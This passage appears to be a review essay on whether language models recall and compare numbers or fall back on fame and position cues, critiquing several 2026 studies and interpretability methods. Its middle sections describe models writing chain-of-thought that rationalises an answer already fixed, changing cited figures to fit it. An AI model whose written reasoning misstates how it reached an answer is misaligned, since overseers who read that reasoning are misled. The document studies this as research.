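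#### Swapping the names

For the ambiguous choices, Lehmann and colleagues repeat the question with only the two names swapped. This reverses the position cue but leaves fame, association and the recalled numbers unchanged.

In larger models such as OLMo2-32B and Mistral-24B, about half of these choices still agree with both predictions after the swap. In about another 30%, the cue formula predicts the other name but the model keeps its answer. Lehmann and colleagues interpret these choices as based on the numbers. Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo2-7B often switch to the other name, as the formula predicts, so those answers had depended on position.

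If a model keeps its answer when the two names are swapped, position didn't decide the answer, but fame still could have. Suppose a model names the Nile in both "the Nile or the Danube" and "the Danube or the Nile". The formula may change its prediction because it gives position a large weight. But the Nile is the more famous river in both versions, so either fame or the recalled lengths could have kept the model's answer the same. The 30% share is also nearly constant across the models, and Lehmann and colleagues note that it may consist of easy pairs with large gaps.

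### When choices follow the numbers

To see what tips the balance, Lehmann and colleagues set aside the questions where numbers and cues agree and compare the numbers-only choices with the cues-only ones. They measure each difference with Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two group averages in units of the typical spread within a group:

*d* = (mean for numbers-only − mean for cues-only) / √((variance for numbers-only + variance for cues-only) / 2)

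For the gap between the two recalled values, *d* rises from about 0.04 in the 1-billion-parameter models to about 0.79 in the 32-billion-parameter models. The gap is measured on a logarithmic scale, so 100 km against 200 km counts the same as 1,000 km against 2,000 km. If the gaps follow bell curves, a randomly chosen numbers-only pair has a wider gap than a randomly chosen cues-only pair 51% of the time in the smallest models and 71% of the time in the largest. The size of the gap therefore makes almost no difference to which signal the smallest models follow.

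Cues-only choices also tend to involve larger recall errors, and numbers that vary more from one wording to another. This pattern is also strongest in the largest models. To score each recalled value, Lehmann and colleagues divide its error by the average of the recalled and true values, which gives a number from 0 to 2. For example, Qwen3-32B recalls 120 km for the Breg, which is 49 km long, for a score of 0.84. It recalls 76 km for the Krka, which is 73 km long, for a score of 0.04.

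These are correlations, as Lehmann and colleagues say. They didn't make any model's recall better or worse to see whether its choices changed.

### Choosing a strategy or adding up signals

Lehmann and colleagues conclude that models switch between comparing numbers and following cues, and that larger models choose between these strategies more sensibly. They also suggest that larger models are developing a kind of metacognition, an ability to judge how reliable their own knowledge is. This would resemble how people fall back on fame when they doubt their own figures.

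A simpler account needs no choice of strategy. Suppose a model adds up all its signals every time, with the recalled numbers pushing towards one name and the cues pushing towards the other. When they conflict, the log-odds of following the numbers are

*w* × *g* − *c*,

where *g* is the recalled gap in doublings, *w* is the weight on the numbers, and *c* is the constant push from the cues. The two imaginary models below have the same cue push, *c* = 0.5, and differ only in *w*.

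| Recalled gap | Follows its numbers, weak signal (*w* = 0.1) | Follows its numbers, strong signal (*w* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a doubling (19% longer) | 38% | 47% |
| Two doublings (four times as long) | 43% | 92% |

The strong-signal model does the same sum on every question, even though it appears to use its numbers when they are decisive and rely on cues when they aren't. Its numbers-only choices would have much wider gaps than its cues-only choices, which is the pattern behind the rise in *d*.

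The simpler account can also explain why recall quality matters. The figures a model uses in a comparison may differ from those it gives when asked directly, and they will differ more if its recall varies with the wording of the question. Unstable recall would then correlate with apparent shortcuts whether or not the model assesses its own reliability.

The simpler account, that models add up signals rather than choose a strategy, seems preferable on present evidence because it explains the same results with fewer mechanisms. Testing between the two would require comparing pairs where the gap between the recalled numbers is the same but the numbers differ in reliability. If models choose a strategy, surface cues should affect answers more when the numbers are unreliable, whereas if models add up signals, the effect should stay constant.

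The comparison has to use log-odds, because the same push from the cues changes a percentage by different amounts depending on the other evidence. With *c* = 0.5 and no signal from the numbers, a model picks the name that the cues favour 62% of the time and the other name 38% of the time. If the numbers add 3 to the log-odds of one name, the model picks that name 97% of the time when the cues agree and 92% when they disagree. The effect of the cues shrinks from 24 points to 5, although *c* is still 0.5.

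Another approach is to ask the same questions many times. A model that sometimes ranks cities by recalled population and sometimes by fame should give answers that mix two rankings. Chawla and colleagues fitted such mixtures to their repeated city comparisons and estimated how many rankings were needed to explain each model's choices. The estimate was one for Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B, about 1.1 for Qwen 3.6 35B, 2.2 for GPT-OSS 20B, 3.0 for Qwen 2.5 14B and 4.9 for OLMo 3 7B.

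The single rankings are consistent with a model that adds up its signals, or one that nearly always uses the same strategy. The multiple rankings look more like switching between strategies, but Chawla and colleagues didn't test whether any of these rankings follows fame. Their mixture model also picks a ranking at random for each answer, whereas Lehmann and colleagues describe a choice of strategy that depends on the pair. The figure for OLMo 3 7B is less certain than the others because, in simulations, the method recovers up to four rankings well but does worse with five.

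Under both accounts, a model can retrieve two values and still choose the famous entity. When the values are close, a small bias toward the famous entity is enough to decide the answer. In the 1-billion-parameter models, the gap between the values hardly affects the choices, which are equally consistent with the models never retrieving the values and with retrieving them but not using them.

### Letting the model write before it answers

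The models made all of these choices directly, without writing out reasoning first. Lehmann and colleagues also ran the three Qwen3 models in thinking mode, in which a model writes out reasoning before its answer. They used the same questions, added a marker that opens the reasoning, and allowed up to 1,024 tokens.

Accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and internal consistency rose by almost the same amount. In the balanced test, the effects of fame, word association and order became negligible for the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models. For Qwen3-1.7B, fame and association mattered about as much as before, and order mattered less but still had a strong effect.

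We can tell which errors disappeared because accuracy and consistency rose by the same amount. Here *b* is the share of questions on which only the recalled numbers are right, and *c* is the share on which only the choice is right. If accuracy rises by 7 points while the recalled numbers stay fixed, *b* − *c* falls by 7. If consistency also rises by 7 points, *b* + *c* falls by 7. Together, these mean that *b* falls by 7 and *c* doesn't change, so the gain came from questions where the model already gave numbers in the right order when asked for them separately.

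The breakdown into four kinds of choice implies a somewhat larger rise in consistency. Numbers-only choices increased by about 6 points and choices agreeing with both by about 5, for a total of about 11. The two sets of figures may weight the attributes differently. Even with an 11-point rise, most of the change would be a fall in *b*.

About half of the cues-only choices that remained in thinking mode were right, a higher share than before. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes treat their numbers as unreliable and give weight to other signals. But even without this effect, the share of right answers among the contradictory choices must rise if *b* shrinks and *c* stays the same. With *b* falling from 25% to 18% and *c* fixed at 10%, the share rises from 29% to 36%.

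#### Better use of numbers, or better numbers?

Internal consistency stayed well short of 100% in thinking mode, partly because Lehmann and colleagues compared the new choices with numbers they had collected with thinking off. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B gave 1 million Scoville units for the Dragon's Breath pepper and 1.4 million for the Trinidad Scorpion Butch T. In its written reasoning, it put the Dragon's Breath at about 2.5 million, close to the true 2.48 million, and correctly named the Butch T as milder. The model recalled values and then compared them, but its answer counts as inconsistent because it contradicts the earlier numbers.

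Written reasoning may therefore help by improving recall. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) tested three models, including Qwen3-32B, on mostly single-fact questions. With thinking on, the models found answers that they rarely or never produced in 100 attempts without it. When the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one test and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The filler contained no facts, so part of the benefit came from the extra computation. Most of the rest seems to come from writing down related facts, but reasoning that contained false facts more often ended in a wrong answer.

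Calderon and colleagues found that thinking improved Gemini-3-Pro's recall more for rare facts (20.1 points) than for popular ones (11.3 points). By narrowing the gap in recall, thinking could weaken the effect of fame on comparisons even if the model gets no better at using what it recalls.

If Qwen3's gain came mainly from new knowledge, correct choices that contradict the old numbers would become more common, so the steady value of *c* counts against that explanation. But a model might reliably give a river's length when asked only for that, yet fail to retrieve it when comparing two rivers. Thinking would then restore a number the model could already produce. To distinguish this from better use of the numbers, researchers would need to know whether the model retrieved them during the direct choice.

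### Is the answer settled before the reasoning?

Lehmann and colleagues read a sample of the written reasoning. In many cases, the model seemed to pick an answer before giving any numbers, and then gave numbers that supported it. In others, it skipped the reasoning or used a rule of thumb.

One of the paper's examples shows several of these behaviors. Asked whether the Breg or the Krka is shorter, Qwen3-32B wrote that the Krka is a bit longer, and only then estimated their lengths at about 30 and 70 km. It then argued that the Krka is famous for its waterfalls and that a longer river has room for more such features, which is close to explicitly inferring length from fame. Its final answer, the Breg, was correct but contradicted the lengths it gave when asked for them directly.

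A model that gives its verdict before the numbers may still have used them, because it may have retrieved both lengths internally and written the conclusion first, as people often do. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a better test, which is to cut the reasoning off after each sentence and ask for the answer at that point. If the answer no longer changes, the remaining text is post-hoc, meaning that the model had already reached its conclusion.

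The results in thinking mode also show that the reasoning can't all be post-hoc. If Qwen3 had only justified the answers it would have given directly, its accuracy and susceptibility to cues would have stayed the same. Written reasoning changed many answers, though it may have merely justified others.

#### Asking the question both ways

Comparison questions can also reveal reasoning that is written to support a fixed answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues ask a model to reason step by step about both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", collecting ten answers to each question for 4,834 such pairs. Answering "yes" to both, or "no" to both, is a contradiction.

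A pair is flagged if the model is right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on its reverse, and if the errors fit a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" to that type of question. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. All of these models are now old.

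The numbers in the reasoning sometimes change to fit the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly answered "yes" both when asked whether *The Great Hunt* was longer than the novel *House of Leaves* and when asked the reverse. It consistently put *House of Leaves* at about 700 pages, but it put *The Great Hunt* at over 800 pages in seven of ten answers to the first question and at about 600 in all ten answers to the second.

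Arcuschin and colleagues call this rationalisation, but they acknowledge that the wording might affect which number the model recalls. The model would then really be comparing the numbers, but using different ones each time. This can't explain cases in which the model cites the same facts both times but changes the argument. Across the eight models with at least 30 flagged pairs, these cases made up a median of 18% of flagged pairs, while only the facts changed in a median of 52%.

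For the models with the lowest rates, ambiguous questions are also a problem. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their pairs remain ambiguous, several times the rate they report for the best models but far too little to explain a rate of 13%.

The test doesn't measure the effect of fame. The main text describes a filter that removes obscure entities, but the appendix says the filter keeps only entities that ChatGPT-4o rated 5 or lower for popularity on a scale of 1 to 10. The examples, such as the salt flat Salar de Arizaro and the town of Swainsboro in Georgia, fit the appendix. The test does detect something like a position bias, because answering "yes" to both "Is X longer than Y?" and "Is Y longer than X?" amounts to choosing whichever river is mentioned first.

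#### Signs of an early answer in 2026 studies

Several studies have since used probes, which are simple formulas trained on a model's internal activity, to predict the model's final answer before it writes any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that this worked well on most of its tasks. Shifting the activity in the direction the probe had found often reversed the answer, although the paper cautions that this might act directly on the final word instead of changing an earlier decision.

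Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found the same for decisions about whether to use an external tool. Their interventions reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision instead of arguing against it. Arcuschin and colleagues have weaker evidence for comparisons. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe applied before the reasoning captured about two thirds of the variation in how often the model answered "yes" to different types of question, but it did not predict the answers to individual questions.

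A model that has an answer before it writes out its reasoning may have picked the more famous name, or it may have recalled the facts quickly. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that probes could read the answer earlier in the reasoning of larger models, and suggests that this is because those models store more knowledge. If so, an early answer from a large model may mean that it has already retrieved the facts. For comparison questions, one could test this on pairs where the more famous name conflicts with the model's own recalled numbers, and check which of the two the early answer matches.

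The cue effects nearly disappeared in the two larger Qwen3 models, but this may not extend to other biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models from four families with matched non-reasoning ones on 30 tests of cognitive bias. The reasoning models were no less biased, and their average bias was 0.031 higher (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074). A model can settle which of two rivers is longer by writing down two numbers, but those tests don't ask questions of that kind.

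## Multiple-choice tests that change only how famous the wrong answers are

Researchers can't change how famous the Danube is, but they can keep a multiple-choice question and its right answer the same while replacing obscure wrong answers with famous ones. If a model then makes more mistakes, the fame of the wrong answers is a likely cause.

Abdallah and colleagues ran this experiment with PopMCQ, a benchmark they published in 2026. It has 12,210 questions from four existing sets: EntityQuestions, Natural Questions, WebQuestions and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. Each question has four options, and most do not involve comparing quantities. PopMCQ can therefore help show whether fame affects a model's choice, but not whether the model compares two recalled values.

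### Six versions of each question

GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers for each question, with instructions to mix well-known and obscure names. Abdallah and colleagues measured each option's fame by its Wikipedia page views, a reasonable stand-in for familiarity, and scaled the scores so that the most viewed option in a question gets 1. A program then selected three wrong answers for each version of the question.

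They gave the questions to 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and counted the most probable of the letters A to D as the model's answer. The table shows the results averaged over the models and the four question sets. The last column is the rank correlation between choosing correctly and the fame of the chosen option.

| Version | The three rivals | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
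| Random | Picked at random from the 20 | 42.5% | −0.29 |
| Famous | The three most famous, all more famous than the answer | 43.8% | −0.88 |
| Graded | One high, one medium and one lower in fame, all above the answer | 42.4% | −0.75 |
| One star | The most famous and two of medium fame | 40.1% | −0.57 |
| Obscure | All less famous than the answer | 43.3% | +0.19 |
| None of the above | The most famous and the two least famous; "None of the above" is correct | 14.5% | −0.48 |

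Abdallah and colleagues treat the correlation of about −0.9 with famous wrong answers as their main evidence that models favour popular options. But the models were slightly more accurate with famous wrong answers than with random ones. On MuSiQue, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 44.9% with random wrong answers to 45.5% with famous ones, and Gemma-2-9B's rose from 29.3% to 33.6%, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite's stayed at about 31%.

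They suggest that accuracy can rise because some famous wrong answers have little to do with the question and are easy to rule out. This could hide a real tendency to choose famous answers. But GPT-4o also rated the plausibility of every wrong answer, and its ratings rose slightly with fame (rank correlations of 0.19 to 0.23), which doesn't fit the idea that famous wrong answers are easier to rule out.

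### A correlation built into the questions

When every wrong option is more famous than the right one, every mistake picks a more famous option. The correlation with famous rivals is therefore strongly negative no matter why the model makes mistakes.

We can work out roughly how negative. Suppose every correct choice has a lower fame score than every wrong choice, and no scores are tied. If *p* is the model's accuracy, the rank correlation is

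−√(3*p*(1 − *p*)).

A model that guesses among the four options gets a correlation of −0.75, even though its guesses don't depend on which names are famous. For Llama-3-8B, with an accuracy of 45.5%, the formula gives −0.86, and the reported value is −0.87. Tied scores can make the correlation stronger, and ties are common because the most famous option in every question scores exactly 1. Falcon-7B answered only 26.1% of the MuSiQue questions correctly, which is close to chance, and it also gets −0.87.

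This also undermines some of the other findings. Abdallah and colleagues report that the bias persists in larger models, citing a correlation for the Qwen2.5 family that only moves from −0.895 to −0.845 as accuracy rises from 37.4% to 57.8%. But the questions would produce a correlation of about that strength at either accuracy. They also report that the models were right only about 3% of the time when they chose a very famous option, although their confidence stayed above 50%. When the wrong answers are famous, a very famous option is almost certain to be wrong. The models' confidence may well be too high, but the drop in accuracy comes from how the questions were made.

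### How often should a model pick the famous options?

A better test is to ask which of the wrong answers a model picks. Abdallah and colleagues report a high-popularity selection rate, which their appendix defines as the share of questions in which a model picks one of the two most famous options. With famous rivals, both of these are wrong. If a model spread its errors evenly over the three rivals, two thirds of them would land on the top two, so the expected rate is

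⅔ × (1 − accuracy).

DeepSeek-V2-Lite was wrong on 68.9% of the MuSiQue questions with famous rivals, so its expected rate is 45.9%. Its reported rate is 66.0%, which is the source of the statement in the paper's abstract that models choose popular but wrong answers 66% of the time. The average over all models and question sets is 53.6%. If the reported rate follows its definition, DeepSeek-V2-Lite almost never chose the least famous of the three rivals, which would be strong evidence that it prefers famous answers.

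But the same is true of every open model, including Falcon-7B. Falcon-7B chose the right answer on 26.1% of questions and supposedly chose one of the two most famous rivals on 70.7%, which leaves 3.2% for the remaining rival. A model that is nearly guessing shouldn't choose one option so rarely. With random rivals, Falcon-7B chose from the more famous half of the options 48.4% of the time, just under the 50% expected from guessing.

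For each of the 22 models on MuSiQue, accuracy and the selection rate add up to between 95% and 97%. Nearly every wrong answer therefore seems to be counted as famous, perhaps because the three wrong options often tie for the highest score. If all three count as famous, the expected rate for DeepSeek-V2-Lite is its error rate of 68.9%, so the reported 66.0% does not show that the model favors famous answers.

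The graded version should avoid this problem, since its rivals have different scores. There the models were wrong on 57.6% of questions on average and picked one of the two most famous rivals on 49.4%, compared with an expected 38.4%. This looks like better evidence that fame affects the answers, but Falcon-7B's results again raise a doubt. On MuSiQue it was right 26.2% of the time and picked one of the two most famous rivals the other 73.8%, so it never picked the least famous one. A model that always answered "A" would produce almost the same figures if the rivals appeared in order from most to least famous. Abdallah and colleagues say they randomised the positions of the options, but it is worth checking that they shuffled the rivals as well as the right answer.

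The "None of the above" version provides modest evidence that the models favor famous names. They picked the most famous name 34% of the time, the two obscure names an average of 27.5% each, and the correct option 11%. However, GPT-4o may also have made the famous name a more plausible answer.

### Do the same models succeed when the rivals are obscure?

If a model misses a question because the wrong answers are famous, it should be able to answer correctly when they are obscure. Abdallah and colleagues report that models did so on 29% of the questions they had missed. They conclude that lack of knowledge can't explain those mistakes.

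A model that guessed at random would get 25% of its missed questions right on a second attempt. Replacing famous rivals with obscure ones also changed answers in both directions. On MuSiQue, 17.4% of answers went from wrong to right. Average accuracy didn't improve (36.9% with famous rivals and 36.5% with obscure ones), which implies that almost 18% went from right to wrong.

The obscure version is also a weaker control than its name suggests. Half of the right answers on MuSiQue have a fame score below about 0.1, so there often weren't three less famous candidates, and the program used random wrong answers instead. This must have happened often, because 21 of the 22 models chose options that were on average more famous than the right answer, which would be impossible if every wrong answer were less famous. Reporting results only for questions with three wrong answers less famous than the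 right one would make the comparison much cleaner.

### Mistakes on questions the model can answer

To separate attraction to famous answers from ignorance of the correct ones, Abdallah and colleagues first asked five models the MuSiQue questions without answer options. They then checked how well each model did with famous wrong options on the questions it had answered correctly.

| Model | Questions answered without options | Accuracy on those, famous rivals | Accuracy on all questions, famous rivals |
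|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 336 | 61.0% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 313 | 56.5% | 42.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 229 | 33.5% | 33.6% |
| Phi-4 | 393 | 65.0% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 258 | 42.0% | 31.1% |

The reported combined accuracy on the known questions is 52.0%, although weighting the rows by the number of questions gives about 54%. Either way, the models often failed to select an answer that they had just produced unaided, so a wrong choice doesn't mean that a model lacked the fact.

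These results don't show that fame caused the failures. Showing that would require the models' accuracy on the *same known questions* with random rivals and with obscure ones, and Abdallah and colleagues report neither. Llama-3-8B scored 61% with famous rivals. If it scored 80% with random rivals, then famous ones lowered its accuracy by 19 points, but if it also scored 61% with random rivals, fame made no difference.

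Gemma-2-9B's results show why this baseline matters. The model did no better on questions it could answer than on the whole set, so something about the multiple-choice format seems to have kept it from choosing answers it could otherwise give. For example, it may have had trouble matching an answer to its letter, which would lower its score regardless of which wrong answers were offered.

The paper emphasises that 99.8% of the mistakes on known questions went to an option more famous than the truth. This share should be exactly 100%, because every wrong option was more famous than the correct one. Which wrong option the models chose is more informative. On these questions, they picked one of the two most famous options 35.8% of the time, compared with an expected 32.0% if their errors were spread evenly. Most of the difference comes from Gemma-2-9B (58.5% against 44.3%), and the other four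 models are within about two points of an even spread. This is little evidence that models tend to choose the most famous wrong option, though all three wrong options were famous and may not have differed much in fame.

### Closed commercial models

Accuracy fell in the stronger models. Abdallah and colleagues tested three commercial models and two reasoning models on MuSiQue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-mini from 2024. Newer models have since replaced all four.

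| Model | Random rivals | Famous rivals | Obscure rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

This is what we would expect if fame attracts wrong answers. With 874 questions, drops of 6.4 and 7.4 points are also unlikely to arise by chance. The drop for o1-mini was 5.6 points, the smallest of the five. These accuracy changes are better evidence than any of the correlations, because the design does not force accuracy down when the wrong answers become more famous.

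These tests still don't isolate fame, because the famous wrong answers are different names from the random ones, and a model might choose them more often for other reasons. For instance, a famous queen of France may be a more plausible wrong answer to a question about a royal marriage than an obscure nobleman, because she fits more of the question. Matching the famous and random wrong answers on plausibility would help rule this out.

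Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. When the wrong answers were famous, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reportedly picked one of the two most famous options in 50.5% of questions but was wrong in only 41.3%. Both of those options are always wrong, so the two figures can't both be correct under the paper's definitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures, 52.1% and 44.6%, have the same problem. The accuracies may be sound, but someone should repeat the test before relying on them.

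Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested newer models on questions that are closer to comparison questions, because each offers only two names. They paired scientists with similar careers and had Gemini write a description that fits both, followed by a fact that rules one out. In one example, the model has to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein for a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity.

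The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of the 2,925 questions. The models did better on those questions than on the rest in all eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, though they should have done worse if fame attracted mistakes. The error rate of GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort was 8.2% when the wrong name was more famous and 13.5% otherwise. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with low effort, the rates were 17.4% and 34.2%.

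Hu and colleagues conclude that a raw preference for famous names doesn't explain the mistakes, and that associations between a person and a particular award, institution or field are more likely to be responsible. However, their comparison doesn't rule out such a preference, because they didn't vary fame while holding the question constant. Answering correctly depends on knowing a fact that excludes the wrong scientist. Models know more about famous people, so they can exclude Einstein more easily than an obscure physicist, and this advantage could outweigh a preference for his name.

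Hu and colleagues also asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with low effort answered both questions correctly for 76.3% of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19.0% of those cases. Putting both scientists' profiles in the prompt reduced its overall error rate from 23.9% to 0.2%. So the model could compare the two people when given the facts, and could usually recall the facts when asked about one person at a time, but had trouble doing both at once. These results don't show whether it failed to retrieve the facts while choosing or retrieved them and didn't use them.

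### Dividing out popularity

Abdallah and colleagues propose PopDebias, a correction that adjusts a model's probabilities after the model has read the options. It follows PriDe, an earlier method from *On Large Language Models' Selection Bias in Multi-Choice Questions*. PriDe estimates how much a model favours particular option letters, such as C, and removes that preference from its predictions. PopDebias does the same for fame. It assumes that the probability of each option is proportional to a popularity prior multiplied by the model's score for that option without the effect of fame, so dividing by the prior should recover that score.

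In practice, it multiplies the probability of option *i* by a weight,

*wᵢ* = 1 − *b* × (fame of option *i* / fame of the most famous option),

and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number *b* sets the strength of the correction. A small regression estimates it for each question from the spread of the fame scores, the highest score, the fame and fame rank of the model's choice, and the model's confidence. Abdallah and colleagues fit the regression on about 10% of the questions, using the right answers to learn how much more famous the model's choices are than the truth. A final step pulls the probabilities towards equality, which lowers the model's confidence but normally doesn't change its answer.

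In their worked example, *b* is 0.732 and C is the right answer:

| Option | Fame | Original probability | Weight | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 40% | 0.268 | 22.1% |
| B | 0.60 | 25% | 0.523 | 27.0% |
| C | 0.35 | 20% | 0.722 | 29.8% |
| D | 0.40 | 15% | 0.682 | 21.1% |

The correction raised average accuracy with famous rivals from 43.8% to 75.8%. It gained 7.2 points with random rivals and 2.5 with obscure ones.

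With famous rivals, the right answer is always the least famous option, so a program that picked the least famous name would score 100% without reading the question. Penalising fame moves every model towards that rule, so the large gain doesn't mean that the models already knew the answers. Falcon-7B's accuracy rose from 26.5%, barely above guessing, to 76.2%, and it seems much more likely that the improvement came from the fame scores than from hidden knowledge that the correction uncovered. Smaller gains with random rivals have a similar explanation, because Abdallah and colleagues kept only questions with at least three candidates more famous than the right answer.

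PriDe changed accuracy by less than two points, but it had no access to the fame scores. On MuSiQue, warning the models not to choose by popularity raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 45.5% to 48.3% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 42.0% to 37.8%. A prompt asking the models to think step by step had little effect. But that prompt ended with "Answer:" and the scoring used the next letter, so the models apparently had no chance to write out their reasoning. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Qwen3's gains on comparison questions in thinking mode.

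Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, studied university questions on biopsychology and immunopharmacology, and a set of general science questions. They searched Wikipedia for passages related to each question's options, without using the question itself, and identified the option that most of the passages resembled. Always picking that option scored up to 9 percentage points above guessing, so right answers tended to be the more prevalent ones. Ordinary exams may therefore need a correction that favours popular answers, since penalising popularity could lower a model's score. The penalty could also lower scores on the city pairs used by Lehmann and colleagues, where the more famous city is usually the larger one.

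## Evidence from inside the model on whether recall is bypassed

Suppose a model gives the Alder's length as 290 km and the Brill's as 250 km when asked about each river separately, but names the better-known Brill when asked which is longer. There are at least four possible explanations.

The first possibility, no retrieval, is that the model never recalled the two lengths while comparing the rivers. If so, the size of the gap between the lengths would not affect its choices, and its internal activity would contain no information about the lengths beyond what one could guess from the rivers' names.

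Another possibility is outweighing, in which the model retrieves both lengths but fame influences its answer more. If so, fame would override length mostly in pairs with similar lengths, and both lengths would be as easy to detect inside the model as they are on questions it answers correctly.

The weak-retrieval explanation is that the model recalls the lengths too weakly for them to determine its answer. If so, its errors would cluster on rivers whose lengths it gives inconsistently, and its internal representations of those lengths would be weaker or noisier than usual.

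The last is distortion, in which fame changes the retrieved value before the comparison. The model might state 250 km for the Brill when asked directly but use 320 km in the comparison. It would then be comparing the numbers correctly, and measurements of its internal activity would show the Brill ahead.

When Lehmann and colleagues held the models' stated numbers fixed in their balanced test, fame still affected choices. This counts against distortion as a full account, although the test would miss a distortion that arises only during the comparison. The result doesn't favour any of the other three explanations, since under each of them a model can state the right numbers and still name the wrong river. Choosing among them requires measurements taken while the model compares.

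### Probing: reading a value from the model's activity

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can train the probes described earlier to predict an attribute, such as a person's birth year, from these hidden states.

El-Shangiti and colleagues probed Llama3-8B while it answered questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They studied birth years, death years and latitudes, and kept only entities whose values the model output correctly when prompted. Their formula, applied to the hidden state at the last token of each name, accounted for more than 80% of the variation in each attribute.

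A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. With the best of ten wordings, the model compared birth and death years correctly about 75% of the time, but latitudes only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet the model could output the latitudes, and the probe could recover them. This suggests that failure to retrieve the figures isn't the only cause of wrong comparisons. The evidence is not conclusive, because a probe might estimate a city's latitude from its country even if the model hasn't retrieved the figure.

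To test whether the model uses what the probe finds, El-Shangiti and colleagues pushed the second name's hidden state *h* along the main direction *v* that the probe had found:

*h* ← *h* + α*v*/‖*v*‖,

where α sets the size of the push. This is meant to work like changing the person's birth year. For birth and death years, answers flipped clearly more often than after a push in a random direction. For latitudes, the difference was smaller. The effect appeared only in roughly the first half of the layers, presumably because the model has by then passed the information on to later tokens.

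The researchers conclude that models extract the two values and then compare them. The results support this for at least some questions, but the measure counts any flipped answer, whether or not the change matches the direction of the intervention. They also fitted the probe only on comparisons that the model had answered correctly, which left out the errors that matter here, where a model's answer contradicts its own numbers.

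### Patching: a comparison circuit in a small model

Activation patching tests what an answer depends on by moving a hidden state from one run of the model to another. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, do this in three steps:

1. They run the model on a question and record its hidden states.
2. They replace one item in the question, such as a name, so that the answer changes, and record the hidden states again.
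3. They rerun the original question but substitute one hidden state from the changed run.

If the answer changes in the third step, it depends on the information in that hidden state.

Researchers trained a small eight-layer model on invented facts about 1,000 entities. Each entity had 20 attributes, each randomly assigned one of 20 ordered values. The training data stated all the values but only some of the comparisons. The model learned to answer unseen comparisons when training continued long after it had memorised its examples, a delayed improvement known as grokking. It could even compare entities that had never appeared in a training comparison.

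Patching, combined with a method for translating hidden states into tokens, showed that the model did this by recall-then-compare. By the fifth layer it had retrieved the two values in parallel, one at each name, and the remaining layers compared them.

Because the values were random, the model could not learn to predict them from fame. Models trained on web text can learn that shortcut for rivers and cities. *Grokked Transformers* therefore shows that a model can learn to retrieve and compare values, but not that models trained on ordinary text usually do.

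*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), a later study of the related task of chaining two facts together, found that a model that goes through grokking does not necessarily use the general mechanism. Correct answers to unseen questions therefore do not by themselves show how a model reached them.

### When models had to write the facts first

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, had earlier found that models were poor at comparing facts without writing them out. They trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people until the models could state a person's university subject about 98% of the time. They then taught the models to compare subjects by an arbitrary "luckiness" ranking, training on half of the people and testing on the other half.

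| Comparison | Baseline | Direct answer | After writing out the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luckiness of two people's subjects | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| Order of two people's birth months | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |

Practice at writing out the facts didn't help the models much when they later had to answer directly. Padding the answer with dots made no noticeable difference either, which suggests that these models needed the written facts and not just extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues found that filler text helped, but they tested a much newer model on questions that required recall, not comparison.

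Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on celebrities whose birth dates it could give correctly 99% of the time. Without writing out the dates, it chose correctly in 71.1% of comparisons between people born from 1900 to 1950, but in only 52.3% of those between people born from 1900 to 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the amount of training data may explain the difference. Smaller age gaps could also explain it, since people born in the same decade are harder to put in order.

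The 2023 researchers now look too pessimistic in thinking that the weakness might be inherent to generative language models and hard to overcome by making models larger. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to compare values without writing them, and in Chan and colleagues' tests, OLMo2-32B usually chose the larger country directly. The 2023 results are still a clear example of models that could state two facts but couldn't use them together.

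### Can one quantity change another?

A model's internal estimate of length can be distorted only if something other than length affects it. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, looked for this kind of influence between numerical attributes. They fitted a probe for one attribute, such as area, and applied it to hidden states from questions about another, such as population. The tests covered 402 people, 777 places and four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

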